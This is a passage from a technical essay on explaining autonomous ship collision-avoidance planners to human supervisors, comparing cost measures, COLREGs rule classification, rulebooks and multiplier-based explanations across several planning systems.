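A range of distances would convey the uncertainty better than a single number, but adding a separate range for the time could mislead. If the display gives a CPA distance of 10 to 80 metres and a time of 40 to 90 seconds, an officer might picture a 10-metre pass in 40 seconds. Yet the ships might pass that close only if the other ship is slow, in which case the pass would come later. Dietrich and colleagues show that calculating the two ranges independently loses this relationship between distance and time. In their crossing example, a test based on the best estimate of the other ship's motion found no danger, but 19 per cent of 10,000 sampled combinations of position and velocity led to a collision.

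One alternative is to report the share of predicted outcomes that lead to a collision, such as "19 in 100 predicted outcomes lead to a collision, compared with 2 in 100 after the turn" (the second figure is invented). This measure combines distance and time correctly, and a planner that already computes probabilities, like the version of SB-MPC by Tengesdal and colleagues, could provide it with little extra computation.

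Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026) go further in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*. Their planner, tested in a simulated harbour entry, stores the probability of every severity level for each hazard, such as a collision or a grounding, at each point it considers. It then combines these probabilities into a single risk index between 0 and 1, using severity weights chosen by the designers. Displaying that index would bring back the original difficulty with raw costs, but the stored probabilities are meaningful on their own. The planner also rejects any stretch of path where the index exceeds a fixed limit. For a foil rejected for this reason, the display could name the hazard that contributed most to the index.

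However, the probabilities depend on the model behind them. Gezer and colleagues define them as degrees of belief, based partly on judgements built into the model, and acknowledge that the model does not represent uncertainty about those judgements. An officer can check a predicted distance against the radar as the encounter unfolds, but cannot check a 2 per cent chance of collision in this way. For most encounters, it is probably better to give a distance with a range, a time and the name of the ship, and to provide the probability on request.

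## What rule numbers and control offsets leave out

When the largest saving is on rule compliance or change of course, the supervisor reads a rule number or an offset in degrees instead of a distance. Any officer would recognize both, but the number may be for the wrong rule, and the offset may only repeat what the map already shows.

### How a head-on meeting becomes Rule 15

At every step of each simulated path, SB-MPC reruns its geometric tests and combines the results into a yes or no for Rule 14 (head-on) and for Rule 15 (crossing), without ever classifying the encounter itself.

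That is why the 15-degree port turn in the worked encounter counts as a breach in a crossing, although the ships meet almost exactly bow to bow. The tests first matter after 41 seconds, when the ships come within 200 metres of each other. By then the other ship is 33 metres east and 197 metres north of one's own, on a bearing of 9.5 degrees. One's own ship is heading 15 degrees west of north, which puts the other ship 24.5 degrees off the bow. With the angles that Hagen used, the tests come out like this:

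| Test | Condition | Value after 41 seconds | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Within 200 m | 200 m | Yes |
| Starboard | To the right of own heading | 24.5° to the right | Yes |
| Head-on, directions of travel | Within 22.5° of exactly opposite | 15° from opposite | Yes |
| Head-on, position | Within 15° of straight ahead | 24.5° | No |
| Crossing | Directions differ by more than 68.5° | 165° | Yes |
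| Overtaken | Directions differ by less than 68.5°, other ship faster | 165°, same speed | No |

Hagen's extra condition for a crossing holds too, so the display would print Rule 15 instead of Rule 14.

This is the usual result for an early port turn, because the smallest turn on the list and the limit for "ahead" are both 15 degrees. A ship that was dead ahead is 15 degrees off the bow as soon as one's own ship has turned, and the angle then grows. In the worked encounter, the other ship starts slightly to port, so it stays within the limit for about 15 seconds, but it is still 448 metres away when it passes outside. If the designers had set the rule distance to 500 metres instead of 200, the head-on test would have passed. The number on the screen can therefore change with a setting unrelated to the difference between the two rules.

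The definitions that Johansen and colleagues published have a second problem. Their crossing test accepts any difference in direction above 68.5 degrees, including exactly opposite courses, so a ship that passes the head-on test always passes the crossing test too. Designers could delete the head-on test without changing the ship's behavior, but a program that checked for Rule 15 (crossing) first would never print Rule 14 (head-on).

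In *Monford Management Ltd v Afina Navigation Limited* (2026), the English Court of Appeal held that once Rule 14 applies, it applies until the risk of collision has passed. The case concerned two bulk carriers, the *Kiveli* and the *Afina I*, which collided off Greece in 2021. Twenty-two minutes before the collision, they were on courses within 7 degrees of exactly opposite. The *Kiveli*'s owners argued that even if Rule 14 applied at first, the ships were crossing from about seven minutes before the collision, when the *Kiveli* was some 9 degrees off the other ship's starboard bow. The court rejected this argument, under which obeying Rule 14 would soon stop the rule from applying, because a turn to starboard quickly takes each ship out of the other's view ahead. SB-MPC's tests start afresh at every step, so they switch from head-on to crossing in the way the court rejected.

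A supervisor given the wrong rule number could misjudge what the other ship will do. Under Rule 15, if the other ship is to starboard, it should hold its course. Under Rule 14, it should turn to its own starboard, so a port turn would take one's own ship towards it. The *Afina I* had been turning to starboard for several minutes when the *Kiveli* turned hard to port and struck it. The trial judge put 80 per cent of the fault on the *Kiveli*.

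The obvious fix is to classify the encounter once, before any manoeuvre, and keep the label. Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, do this in software that scores ships' tracks. By default, the software classifies an encounter as head-on if each ship lies within 13 degrees of the other's bow when the ships first detect each other. In the worked encounter both angles are 1.9 degrees, so the label is Rule 14. Some planners also store the encounter type. *A COLREGs-Compliant Motion Planner for Autonomous Maneuvering of Marine Vessels* (2020) treats it as a state and allows only certain switches between states. A designer could add such a label to SB-MPC's display without changing its costs. Jose and colleagues may well assign their rule numbers in a similar way, so the error is in the published tests but may not appear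 on their screen.

A program needs a boundary to label a meeting as head-on, and the COLREGs don't give one. The *Kiveli*'s owners wanted a limit of 3 degrees either side of the bow. The law firm Penningtons' *Kiveli collision with Afina I* explains that the court found nothing to suggest that the drafters had meant this limit. The nautical assessor at the trial used 5 degrees, while Woerner and colleagues use 13 and Hagen uses 15. But under Rule 14 a vessel in doubt must assume that the meeting is head-on, so the program should print "Rule 14" in a borderline case.

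### A breach without a size

Even the right number leaves out how serious the breach is. These are three port turns in the worked encounter:

| Port turn | CPA distance | Rule recorded | Rule penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 58 m | 15 | 3 |
| 30° | 136 m | 15 | 3 |
| 45° | 211 m | None | 0 |

A mariner would say that all three break Rule 14 and would worry most about the first. The planner gives the first two the same penalty and the third none. The penalty also doesn't depend on how long a breach lasts. The supervisor cannot tell from the number whether the designers set that penalty at 3, as Hagen did, or at 10.

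An empty entry can also mislead. The entry for the proposed 15-degree turn to starboard lists no breach, but Rule 8 requires a turn that other vessels can readily notice. Woerner and colleagues report that common practice often requires at least 30 degrees, and that the minimum in case law is 35. They warn that cost functions which favour the present course can easily produce smaller turns, as SB-MPC's does here. It would be accurate to record "no breach of Rule 14 or 15", but not "complies with the COLREGs".

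Officers treat some rule breaches as acceptable. In the trial by Jose and colleagues, the three officers who rejected one proposal preferred an alternative that breaks a rule. A rule number would not have been enough for them to judge that alternative. They would have needed to know how close its path came to the other ships and whether those ships would agree to it.

### Rules inside other terms

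SB-MPC follows several traffic rules through cost terms that are not named after those rules, so the supervisor can be shown a distance or a course offset when the explanation is about a rule.

The safety distance reflects Rule 16 and Rule 18, which gives priority to certain vessels, such as those that are fishing. Suppose designers set it to 80 metres for fishing vessels and leave it at 40 for others. With the weights used before, a pass at 60 metres, a minute away, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, has a cost of 2.6 if the other vessel is fishing and zero if it isn't. The display would show 60 metres in both cases, whereas the phrase "inside the 80 metres kept from fishing vessels" would give the reason for the cost.

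The planner represents Rule 17, which tells the stand-on vessel to keep its course and speed, through penalties for changing them. Suppose another ship is crossing from port and will pass clear. The planner holds course, and the officer asks why it doesn't turn away to be safe. The procedure's explanation would be that holding course requires no course change, while turning away requires one of 15 degrees. An officer would have said "because we are the stand-on vessel". Labelling the penalty term "Rule 17" wouldn't help, because the planner applies the same penalty on an empty sea and when its own ship has to give way. The display could state the ship's role as a fact about the traffic, but shouldn't present it as something the planner calculated.

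The preference for starboard is the hardest to see, because it is only a difference between two weights. When a ship is overtaking a slower vessel dead ahead, Rule 13 allows it to pass on either side. If turns of 15 degrees to port and to starboard are equally safe, Hagen's weights give the starboard turn a cost 0.02 lower, because a change of command has a weight of 1.2 to port and 0.9 to starboard. The two plans differ only on this term, so the procedure must select it. If the display uses the course offset as its measure, the officer reads that both plans change course by 15 degrees, which doesn't explain the choice. A useful sentence would have to mention the weights: "Both turns are equally safe, and the planner is set to prefer starboard."

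Such ties are the worst result Hagen's weights can produce. The port weight is 33 per cent above the starboard weight. If it were more than 44 per cent above, a 75-degree turn to port would cost more than a 90-degree turn to starboard, and the display would present the 90-degree turn as the smaller one.

The meaning of an offset can also differ between planners. The planner in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* builds Rule 8 into its penalty on changes of course and speed, so that it favours manoeuvres that other vessels can readily observe. That planner may reject a turn because it is too small, so "takes a smaller course change" could count against a manoeuvre.

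### Offsets that repeat the manoeuvre

A course offset is the most exact of the measures. It comes straight from the list of candidates, involves no prediction about other ships, and is in the unit officers use for helm orders. But it only describes the manoeuvre. An officer who asks why the ship should turn 15 degrees to starboard rather than 45 degrees to port can already see both figures in the panel above the explanation, so repeating them doesn't answer the question.

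What the officer might not know is what the larger turn would cost the ship. Suppose each turn lasts one minute at 5 metres per second, followed by a minute at the same angle back to the route. The ship sails 600 metres either way. At 15 degrees it advances 580 metres along its route, and at 45 degrees only 424. The first manoeuvre therefore loses about 4 seconds and the second about 35. A template could use those figures:

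> Turning 15° to starboard delays the ship by about 4 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for the best turn to port.

This explanation also reflects the planner's cost fairly accurately. The planner's penalty is proportional to the square of the offset, so it is nine times as large for the 45-degree turn as for the 15-degree one. If both turns last equally long, the lost time is nearly nine times as long, because the share of the distance lost is 1 − cos χ, which is close to half of χ² for moderate angles. If their durations differ, the delay no longer follows the penalty, though it is still what the officer cares about. The explanation also shows how little is at stake, since few officers would let 31 seconds decide which side to pass on.

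A speed offset is useful mainly when it shows whether other vessels would notice the change. Heistand and Payne, in *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres*, judge that a speed change of less than 5 knots is very hard to see from another ship because the bow wave and wake look much the same. In the worked encounter, slow ahead reduces speed by 2.5 metres per second (4.9 knots), just under that threshold.

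### Transition behaviour

"Transition behaviour" has no natural unit like metres or degrees, so a designer would have to invent its values. The simplest scheme has two values, "continues the manoeuvre" and "breaks it off", which fits a penalty that applies only when the ship abandons a turn that follows the rules. An explanation could then name the turn: "Continues to pass port to port. The alternative breaks off the starboard turn begun 20 seconds ago."

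Counting course changes would give a finer scale. Heistand and Payne score a vessel as cos(n/6), where n is its number of course changes, until that falls to zero. One change scores 0.99, five score 0.67 and ten score zero. An officer would understand "a third change of course in two minutes" without explanation, but would have no use for a score of 0.67. However, the count would match the planner's cost less closely, because a ship can change course several times without abandoning its manoeuvre.

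### Scores for following the rules

Engineers have had to quantify rule breaches to test collision avoidance software. According to *Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* (2023), verifying such software takes many simulations, which creates a need for automatic evaluation.

Woerner and colleagues give each rule a score from 0 to 100 per cent. For Rule 14 they look at which way the ship turned, how early, how far, and on which side the ships passed. They suggest this formula for the passing side:

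score = ((sin α − 1) / 2)² × ((sin β − 1) / 2)²

β is the direction of the other ship from one's own bow at the CPA, and α is the direction of one's own ship from the other's bow. Both are positive to starboard. The score is 1 if the ships pass exactly port to port, with both angles at −90 degrees, and 0 if they pass starboard to starboard. In the worked encounter, the proposed turn scores 98 per cent, and every port turn on the list scores close to 0, including the 45-degree one that SB-MPC does not penalise. The proposed turn does lose marks for its size. With the default settings, the deduction for a turn that is hard to notice falls steadily from 50 per cent at 0 degrees to nothing at 30, so a 15-degree turn loses 25 per cent.

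These scores were not meant for a bridge display, and the percentages have the same weakness as raw costs. Woerner and colleagues say the percentages depend largely on how the evaluator tunes them. The quantities used to calculate them are more useful for explanations, because an officer can check statements such as "passes starboard to starboard" and "half the customary 30 degrees."

Heistand and Payne combine ten metrics into one number between 0 and 1, to show whether a new version of the software handles a test better than the previous one did. The closest distance counts three times, the distance at which the vessel crosses the other's bow counts twice, and the other eight metrics count once each. In two simulated crossings, a vessel that turned back and forth before giving way scored 0.74, and one that made a single obvious turn scored 0.99.

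No metric records the direction of a turn. Suppose the other ship in the worked encounter starts 20 metres to starboard instead of to port. Rule 14 still requires a turn to starboard, which now takes one's own ship across the other's bow and past it at 58 metres. A port turn crosses no bow and passes at 98 metres. It does better on the two metrics with the most weight and equally well on the rest, so the turn that breaks the rule gets the higher score. The score may still be usable for comparing two versions of one program, but an explanation that cited it would give the supervisor a reason to turn the wrong way.

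Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time, can keep each breach in its own unit. It gives each requirement, such as "the distance always stays above 40 metres", a margin as well as a true-or-false result. For "always", the margin is the smallest amount by which the quantity clears its limit during the encounter, and a negative margin means a breach. The proposed turn has a margin of +58 metres on the distance requirement, and holding course has −20 metres. On "the course changes by at least 30 degrees to starboard", the proposed turn has −15 degrees. The margin for two requirements together is the smaller of the two, but 58 metres can't be compared with −15 degrees until somebody chooses a scale for each. Choosing those scales reintroduces the designers' weights, so a display should show the margins separately.

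### Putting the rules in order

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes another approach, which does without weights and is used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules ordered by priority, each with something like a measure of how badly an outcome violates it. In the simplest case, the rules form a single list. To compare two plans, the software goes down the list to the first rule on which their violations differ and prefers the plan with the smaller violation.

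For the worked encounter, the list might be:

1. Stay at least 40 metres from other ships.
2. In a head-on meeting, pass port to port.
3. Lose as little time as possible.

Holding course loses to the proposed turn on the first rule, by 20 metres. The 45-degree port turn loses on the second, so an officer who asked "why not turn to port?" would now be told about Rule 14. The explanation always gives the reason that decided the comparison, because no lower rule can outweigh it. The drawback of this strict ordering is that a pass at 39 metres would lose to a pass at 41 even if the wider one delayed the ship by ten minutes. A rulebook also allows rules of equal or undecided rank, which may leave neither of two plans preferred.

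Designers can be stricter still and exclude every plan that breaks a rule. The explanation is then that the foil was not allowed. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* notes that this ensures strict compliance but leaves fewer manoeuvres to choose from. Its canal planner penalises violations instead, so it can break a rule when no compliant manoeuvre exists.

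A rulebook for ships would need an order of priority that the COLREGs don't spell out. In *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, Verma, Varghese and colleagues give the example of a deep-draught tanker in a narrow channel, which may at the same time have to hold its course under Rule 9, give way under Rule 15 and keep clear as an overtaking vessel under Rule 13. The order they propose, based on court decisions and legal principles, puts immediate danger first, then the status of the vessels, visibility, channels or traffic lanes, and finally whether the ships are overtaking, meeting head-on or crossing. Their program records each step and every rule that overrides another. They report that it reproduced expert decisions in three invented scenarios.

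A record of overrides would suit contrastive explanations such as "Rule 9 applies instead of Rule 15, because the ship is in a narrow channel." A lawyer would still need to check the record. Verma and colleagues cite the first judgment in the *Kiveli* case as authority that Rule 14 overrides Rule 15. The Court of Appeal treats the two rules as mutually exclusive, so neither overrides the other, and which one applies depends only on the kind of encounter the ships are in. A display that printed "Rule 14 overrides Rule 15" would give the officer the correct rule number but misstate why that rule applies.

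## The same idea in other planners

Planners for robots, cars, greenhouses and refineries also weigh objectives against each other, but not all have separate cost terms like SB-MPC's. A program that explains their decisions may have to work with named objectives, strict limits that have no cost term, or a neural network that outputs only a rudder angle.

### A delivery robot's gains and losses

In *Towards Explainable Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2018) proposed explaining a plan by its objectives and the trade-offs between them. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020), they worked out how to compute alternative plans. Their example is a robot that drives through an office building. Its planner weighs travel time, collisions with obstacles and intrusion on the people who work there.

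The planner uses a Markov decision process, a model in which an action can have several outcomes with known probabilities. The solution is a policy, which gives an action for every situation the robot might reach. The cost is a plain weighted sum:

cost = k₁ × travel time + k₂ × expected collisions + k₃ × intrusiveness

Sukkerd and colleagues call these quantities quality attributes. The designer has to record what each one depends on, such as the length of a corridor, the density of obstacles in it, and whether an area is public or private. The wording then depends on the type of attribute:

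- Counts of events: "the expected number of collisions is 0.8".
- Standard measurements: a travel time of 10 minutes.
- Properties with no standard unit: the robot is non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two.

Minutes and collisions can't produce the reversals that CPA distance does, because their cost is proportional to the quantity shown. Intrusiveness could produce them. If the designer sets a penalty of 1 for "somewhat intrusive" and 3 for "very intrusive", a route that is somewhat intrusive at four locations costs 4, while one that is very intrusive at a single location costs 3. A reader who saw only the descriptions might well think the first route had the lower cost.

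To find the foils, the program solves the problem again for each attribute, with a limit that forces that attribute to improve. It looks for a Pareto-optimal alternative, meaning that no other policy can do better on one attribute without doing worse on another. The designer sets how large the improvement should be, since the user would learn little from a route two seconds faster. If no policy can improve an attribute, the program reports that it already has its best possible value.

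A template then states what the alternative would gain and lose, and that the planner rated the loss as greater than the gain. In one example, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions. If nothing else differs, the planner's weights must count one collision as worse than 5 / 0.4 = 12.5 minutes of travel. A user who would accept a collision to save five minutes can see that the robot has the wrong priorities. In an experiment, Sukkerd and colleagues found that these explanations helped people judge whether a plan matched a given set of priorities.

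The method would also improve one of the weaker explanations in the worked encounter. Only the change of course can improve there, and the cheapest candidate that keeps the course is to stop, which the procedure used by Jose and colleagues would reject for its speed alone. A template that lists every loss would give this:

> The ship could keep its course by stopping instead. However, this would cut its speed from 5 metres per second to zero, and it would pass the other ship at 20 metres instead of 98.

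The officer now learns about the distance, although it wasn't the largest difference in cost. This makes the sentence longer, and with seven cost terms it could become much longer.

### Rebuilding the foil for a team of robots

SB-MPC simulates every foil on its list before it chooses a manoeuvre. A planner for a team of robots has too many possible plans to simulate them all, so the program in *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) builds a foil when the user asks for one.

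In their test scenarios, a dump truck, two fire trucks and an ambulance clear debris, rescue people, set up a camp and defuse a bomb. The user asks why a particular robot isn't assigned to a particular task. The program makes that assignment, reruns the scheduler and the motion planner, and compares the total time, the time for each task and the time for each robot. It leaves out differences below 10 per cent, a threshold the researchers chose by simulating many foils, and uses a template to turn the rest into sentences.

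If the foil is impossible, there are no times to compare, so the program shows the robots' capabilities and the task's requirements instead. The user can then see, for example, that the task needs a robotic arm and the robot has none.

Unlike the ship explanations, these also show some of the planner's inputs. In one example, the user's plan would take 63.4 minutes instead of 45.55, and the display attributes part of the difference to replacing an ambulance that travels at 40 metres per second with a dump truck that travels at 4. The researchers had planted an error in the ambulance's speed, which should have been 8 metres per second. Comparing costs would not have revealed the error, because the planner's plan was the best one for the wrong speed. With these explanations, participants fixed more planted errors than with an earlier tabular method, but they got no better at judging whether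 a whole plan was correct.

The percentages are a poor choice of measure. The display describes 63.4 minutes as 32 per cent more than 45.55, although the increase is 39 per cent. The program probably divides the difference by something like the average of the two times, which would give about 33 per cent. If so, a task listed as taking "154% more time" would take nearly eight times as long, but a reader would expect about two and a half times. Showing the difference in minutes would avoid this problem.

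### Why a car changes lanes

*A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (Gyevnar, Tamborski and colleagues, 2022) explains a self-driving car's planner, IGP2, by combining a probabilistic model of its decisions with grammar rules. A later method, CEMA, needs only a model that can simulate how the traffic might develop. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests CEMA on IGP2, whose reward has separate components for travel time, forward and sideways acceleration, collisions and reaching the destination.

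To explain an action, CEMA does the following:

1. It returns to the moment just before the action.
2. It simulates 100 possible futures, drawing the other drivers' goals and paths from predicted probabilities.
3. It separates the futures in which the car takes the action from those in which it doesn't.
4. It compares the average of each reward component in the two groups. The component with the largest difference becomes the stated purpose.

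In a second calculation, CEMA looks for causes in the traffic. It describes each vehicle by yes-or-no features, such as "slower than our car" or "stops", and fits a simple statistical model to find which features are associated with the action. This calculation starts from an earlier moment, before the car's previous action.

In one simulated scenario, a vehicle cut in front of the car and slowed down. CEMA's explanation for changing lanes was that it would reduce the time to the goal. The answers to follow-up questions added that the other vehicle would be slower, and then that it would brake and turn right. The ship explanations stop after the first step. An officer learns from them that the original route passes too close to the other ship, but not which of that ship's movements causes this.

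The causes CEMA identified agreed with expert explanations in four scenarios. It still found the main causes when the researchers increased the traffic to 20 vehicles, which gave it 180 features to choose from. In a user study, people rated its explanations about as highly as good ones written by other people.

The ranking in step 4 has a weakness: it compares the sizes of components directly, so the order depends on the units. Suppose a lane change saves 3 seconds and adds 1 metre per second squared of braking. Time ranks first if the designers measure it in seconds, but braking ranks first if they use minutes, since 3 seconds is 0.05 minutes. The ranking also ignores direction, so the top component could be a drawback of the action. SB-MPC's weights at least put its terms on the scale the planner uses to decide.

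### When a limit replaces a penalty

Designers of many controllers set limits on danger or discomfort, such as a minimum distance or a maximum temperature, instead of assigning them costs. The controller then finds the lowest-cost plan that satisfies those limits. Because a limit adds nothing to that plan's cost, a program explaining the plan has no cost term to compare. It can instead use the limit's multiplier, which is the rate at which the lowest possible cost would fall if the designers relaxed the limit slightly.

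A one-variable example shows how this works. A ship would pass another at 20 metres on its present route. Moving x metres to the side adds x metres to that distance and costs 0.01x². The limit is 40 metres, so x must be at least 20, and the cheapest choice is exactly 20, at a cost of 4. To find the multiplier λ, add λ times the shortfall to the cost:

L = 0.01x² + λ × (20 − x)

The slope of L is 0.02x − λ. It must be zero at the best plan, where x = 20, so λ = 0.4 per metre. As a check, a limit of 39 metres would need a move of 19 metres, at a cost of 3.61. This lowers the cost by 0.39, close to the 0.4 given by the multiplier.

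If the limit were 15 metres, the ship's present route would already satisfy it. Relaxing the limit would save nothing, so the multiplier would be zero. A multiplier above zero therefore means that the limit affects the plan.

A multiplier of "0.4 per metre" would be of little use to an officer because its scale is as arbitrary as that of any other cost. But the limit has a name and a unit, so a display can report that the ship moves aside to stay 40 metres away. The multiplier determines which reason to give, as the difference in cost does for SB-MPC, and the limit serves as the measure.

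A strict limit and a heavy penalty can produce the same plan. Suppose the designers replace the limit with a penalty of w for every metre below 40. With w at 0.2, the best plan moves the ship only 10 metres, so it passes at 30 metres. Once w reaches 0.4, the value of the multiplier, the ship moves the full 20 metres. Raising w to 1,000 does not change the plan. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in simulations of a house with a heat pump. As they raised the penalty for uncomfortable temperatures, the controller behaved more and more as if the comfort range were a strict limit.

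The two versions can still lead to different explanations. The original route falls 20 metres short, so moving reduces the penalty by 8 when w is 0.4 and by 20,000 when w is 1,000. With the larger weight, a procedure that picks the largest reduction would choose this reason over almost any other, just because the designers set w so high. The multiplier of the strict limit stays at 0.4 whatever the value of w.

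When the cost is in money or energy, a multiplier can be a useful measure. A building manager can act on the sentence "Allowing the room to be one degree cooler would save about 3 kilowatt-hours" (an invented figure). The estimate holds only for small changes, because another limit may begin to constrain the plan as the first one is relaxed.

Refineries already use multipliers of this kind, called shadow prices. Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, describe operators who want to know why the controller is cutting the feed rate and may switch it off if they get no answer. Their method splits each shadow price among the adjustable inputs, such as steam flow, and pairs each limit with the input mainly responsible for holding it. In a small example, a shadow price of −56.2 consists of −81.4 from one input and +25.1 from another, a partial cancellation that can't be seen from the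 total alone.

Siang and O'Connor applied the method to 200 days of minute-by-minute data from a controller with 30 inputs and 63 controlled quantities. One input held the same limit 99.4 per cent of the time. An engineer can compare such pairings of inputs and limits with the controller's intended design and investigate the odd ones. Shadow prices for temperatures and flows have different units, so the method rescales them before comparing them. Siang and O'Connor chose the scaling that gave the most sensible pairings in practice, but acknowledge that there is no accepted standard for checking the pairings. The pairings can also change when an economic cost changes but the plan doesn't, much as changing SB-MPC's weights can change the stated reason for the same turn.

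### Greenhouses, buildings and a chemical plant

A multiplier shows that a limit matters, but not what is pushing the system towards it. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) adds evidence from a hand-built graph of physical influences, such as sunlight raising the temperature, and from a statistical search through past data for causes that act after a delay.

The program tests possible reasons in a fixed order and stops at the first that the evidence supports:

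1. A safety limit requires the action.
2. The alternatives are not feasible.
3. The action prevents a predicted breach.
4. The action saves money.
5. The action fits past patterns.

To test whether a safety limit caused an action, the program removes the limit and solves the problem again. If the action disappears from the new solution and the system then breaches the limit, the program accepts the limit as the cause. A language model writes up the result but doesn't determine the cause.

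In one example, a greenhouse controller turns on the heating at 05:30. The explanation is that the temperature would otherwise fall to 17.5°C by 10:30, below the minimum of 18°C, because cold air and no sun are forecast. This is effectively a cost measure, though it isn't called one, with "no heating" as the foil and degrees as the unit. The explanation from LIME, a general method that estimates which inputs influenced an output, is that the temperatures inside and outside are low, which is true but omits the forecast and the minimum.

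Naagarajan and colleagues scored the explanations from 0 to 1 by how well they agreed with reasons that people had written:

| Version | Greenhouse | Building | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.478 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Without multipliers | 0.325 | 0.258 | 0.391 |
| Without the physical graph | 0.302 | 0.201 | 0.393 |
| Without past patterns | 0.324 | 0.216 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.356 |

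The full method beats LIME by 54 per cent in the greenhouse, 75 per cent in the building and only 14 per cent in the chemical plant. Naagarajan and colleagues conclude that every source of evidence is essential. That fits the results for the greenhouse and the building, but in the chemical plant removing a source never lowers the score by more than 4 per cent, and removing past patterns slightly raises it.

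The greenhouse result is also weak evidence about multipliers. The limits on temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide in the greenhouse are penalties in the cost function, so they have no multipliers, and the program tests them by removing one penalty at a time. The other two systems provide better evidence, because leaving out their multipliers lowers the score by 35 per cent in the building and 4 per cent in the chemical plant.

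Tuning raises the scores to 0.894 for the building and 0.880 for the chemical plant. Computed multipliers are rarely exactly zero, so the program treats a limit as active only when its multiplier exceeds a cut-off. Tuning adjusts these cut-offs for each system. It is surprising that this alone would more than double the scores. The paper reports that using the greenhouse's cut-offs in the building causes a loss of at most 1 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 0.394 to 0.894. Until someone explains the discrepancy, about 0.4 is the safer estimate for a new installation.

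### Explaining a copy of the controller

Some controllers solve problems so complex that even their engineers struggle to predict what the controllers will do. In *ExAMPC*, Allamaa, Patrinos and Son (2025) record what such a controller does, train a simpler model to imitate it, and then explain that model. They test this method in simulations of automated parking and of a racing car at up to 330 kilometres per hour.

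The method first compresses each planned path into the coefficients of a few smooth curves, which cuts the data by more than 95 per cent. The coefficients have a rough physical meaning. For example, one gives the average speed along the path and another its overall trend. A model then learns to predict the coefficients from the controller's inputs, with a penalty during training that reduces predicted breaches of the controller's limits by 93 per cent. SHAP, a standard attribution method, divides each prediction among the inputs. For measures of overall performance, another technique searches for a short formula that fits the data.

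This can help an engineer identify which conditions make the controller slow or erratic, but it doesn't answer a supervisor's question. "The distance to the pedestrian contributed most to the lower speed" names an input, not the objective that made the lower speed better. It also doesn't compare the lower speed with a foil. Because the explanation describes the imitation, it can be wrong about the controller wherever the two differ.

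### Learned ship planners

A planner that learns by trial and error may have no cost terms when it is running. Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, trained one that sets a ship's rudder every five seconds. One neural network, the actor, chooses the rudder angle. Another, the critic, estimates the total future reward. To make the critic easier to interpret, they gave it separate parts for the waypoint and for each other ship:

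Q = Q(waypoint) + Q(ship 1) + Q(ship 2) + …

This resembles the reward decomposition by Juozapaitis and colleagues, but it gives each ship a separate collision value. A display can therefore colour each ship by the critic's estimate of how dangerous it is. A single collision cost would not show which ships are dangerous.

An officer might not be able to interpret the value itself. The underlying reward uses a zone around the ship that extends 6.4 ship lengths ahead, 3.2 to starboard and 1.6 to port and astern. A danger level rises from 0 at the edge of the zone to 1 at its centre. For the 340-metre ship in the paper, a vessel about 1.1 kilometres dead ahead has a danger level of 0.5, which gives a penalty of 1.0 per time step if the danger is rising and 0.35 if it isn't. The critic estimates the sum of future penalties, with each time step weighted 2 per cent less than the one before.

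A value of about −2.9 could therefore mean 15 seconds at roughly that distance with the danger rising, or 45 seconds with the danger steady. Like a raw cost, the value is an unexplained number, although it applies to a particular ship. The danger level would be a better measure because an officer can picture a vessel halfway into the zone.

The values also have a problem that SB-MPC's costs don't. Each ship's part of the critic receives data on only that ship, but how close the ship will come depends on how one's own ship turns to avoid all the others. The value can therefore only reflect an average over the traffic in training, and it may be quite inaccurate in an unusual encounter.

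Yoshioka and Hashimoto try two ways to show the planner's aim. The first subtracts the value of keeping the rudder straight from the value of the chosen angle, comparing fact and foil for each part. For the second, they add an attention mechanism to the actor to learn how much weight to give each ship, and they multiply that weight by the ship's value. They need the multiplication because the weights always add up to 1, so a harmless ship can receive nearly all the attention once the dangerous ones have passed.

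In their test scenario, the two indicators show a similar trend at about 600 seconds but differ between 200 and 500 seconds. Neither is obviously right, and the paper leaves expert evaluation to later work. Hashimoto, quoted by Osaka Metropolitan University, thinks such explanations can earn the trust of maritime workers, but the paper reports no tests with these workers.

The learned driving planner in *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) predicts a cost for each candidate path at each future moment. A program could use these predictions to show when a rejected path's cost becomes high, but not whether the cause is a pedestrian, a kerb or a slow lorry ahead.

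*Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) gives a learned planner explicit, named costs for collision, speeding, comfort and progress. Its collision cost combines the gap between vehicles, their closing speed and the time to collision. An explanation that reports only the gap could mislead in the same way as one that reports only CPA distance.

If the planner's objectives are hidden, a program can try to infer them from behaviour. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (2025) learns how much weight a vehicle seems to give different rewards and uses those weights to explain its interactions with other traffic. This could help explain the behaviour of someone else's car, but different sets of weights can often produce the same behaviour.

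### What a planner must provide

For cost measures to work, a planner has to meet four conditions:

- It can evaluate the foil in the same way as the plan it chose, even if it has to plan again to do so.
- Its preference divides into separate terms or limits whose effects a program can compare.
- Each term or limit depends on a quantity that the supervisor knows, and the program can record that quantity before the planner converts it into a cost.
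- For the two plans in question, the quantity and the cost agree on which plan is better.

The first three depend on how the designers build the planner, while the last can fail from one encounter to the next.

| Method | How it evaluates a foil | What it can compare | What the user can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sukkerd and colleagues | Solves again with a limit on one attribute | Weighted attributes | Minutes, collisions, levels of intrusion |
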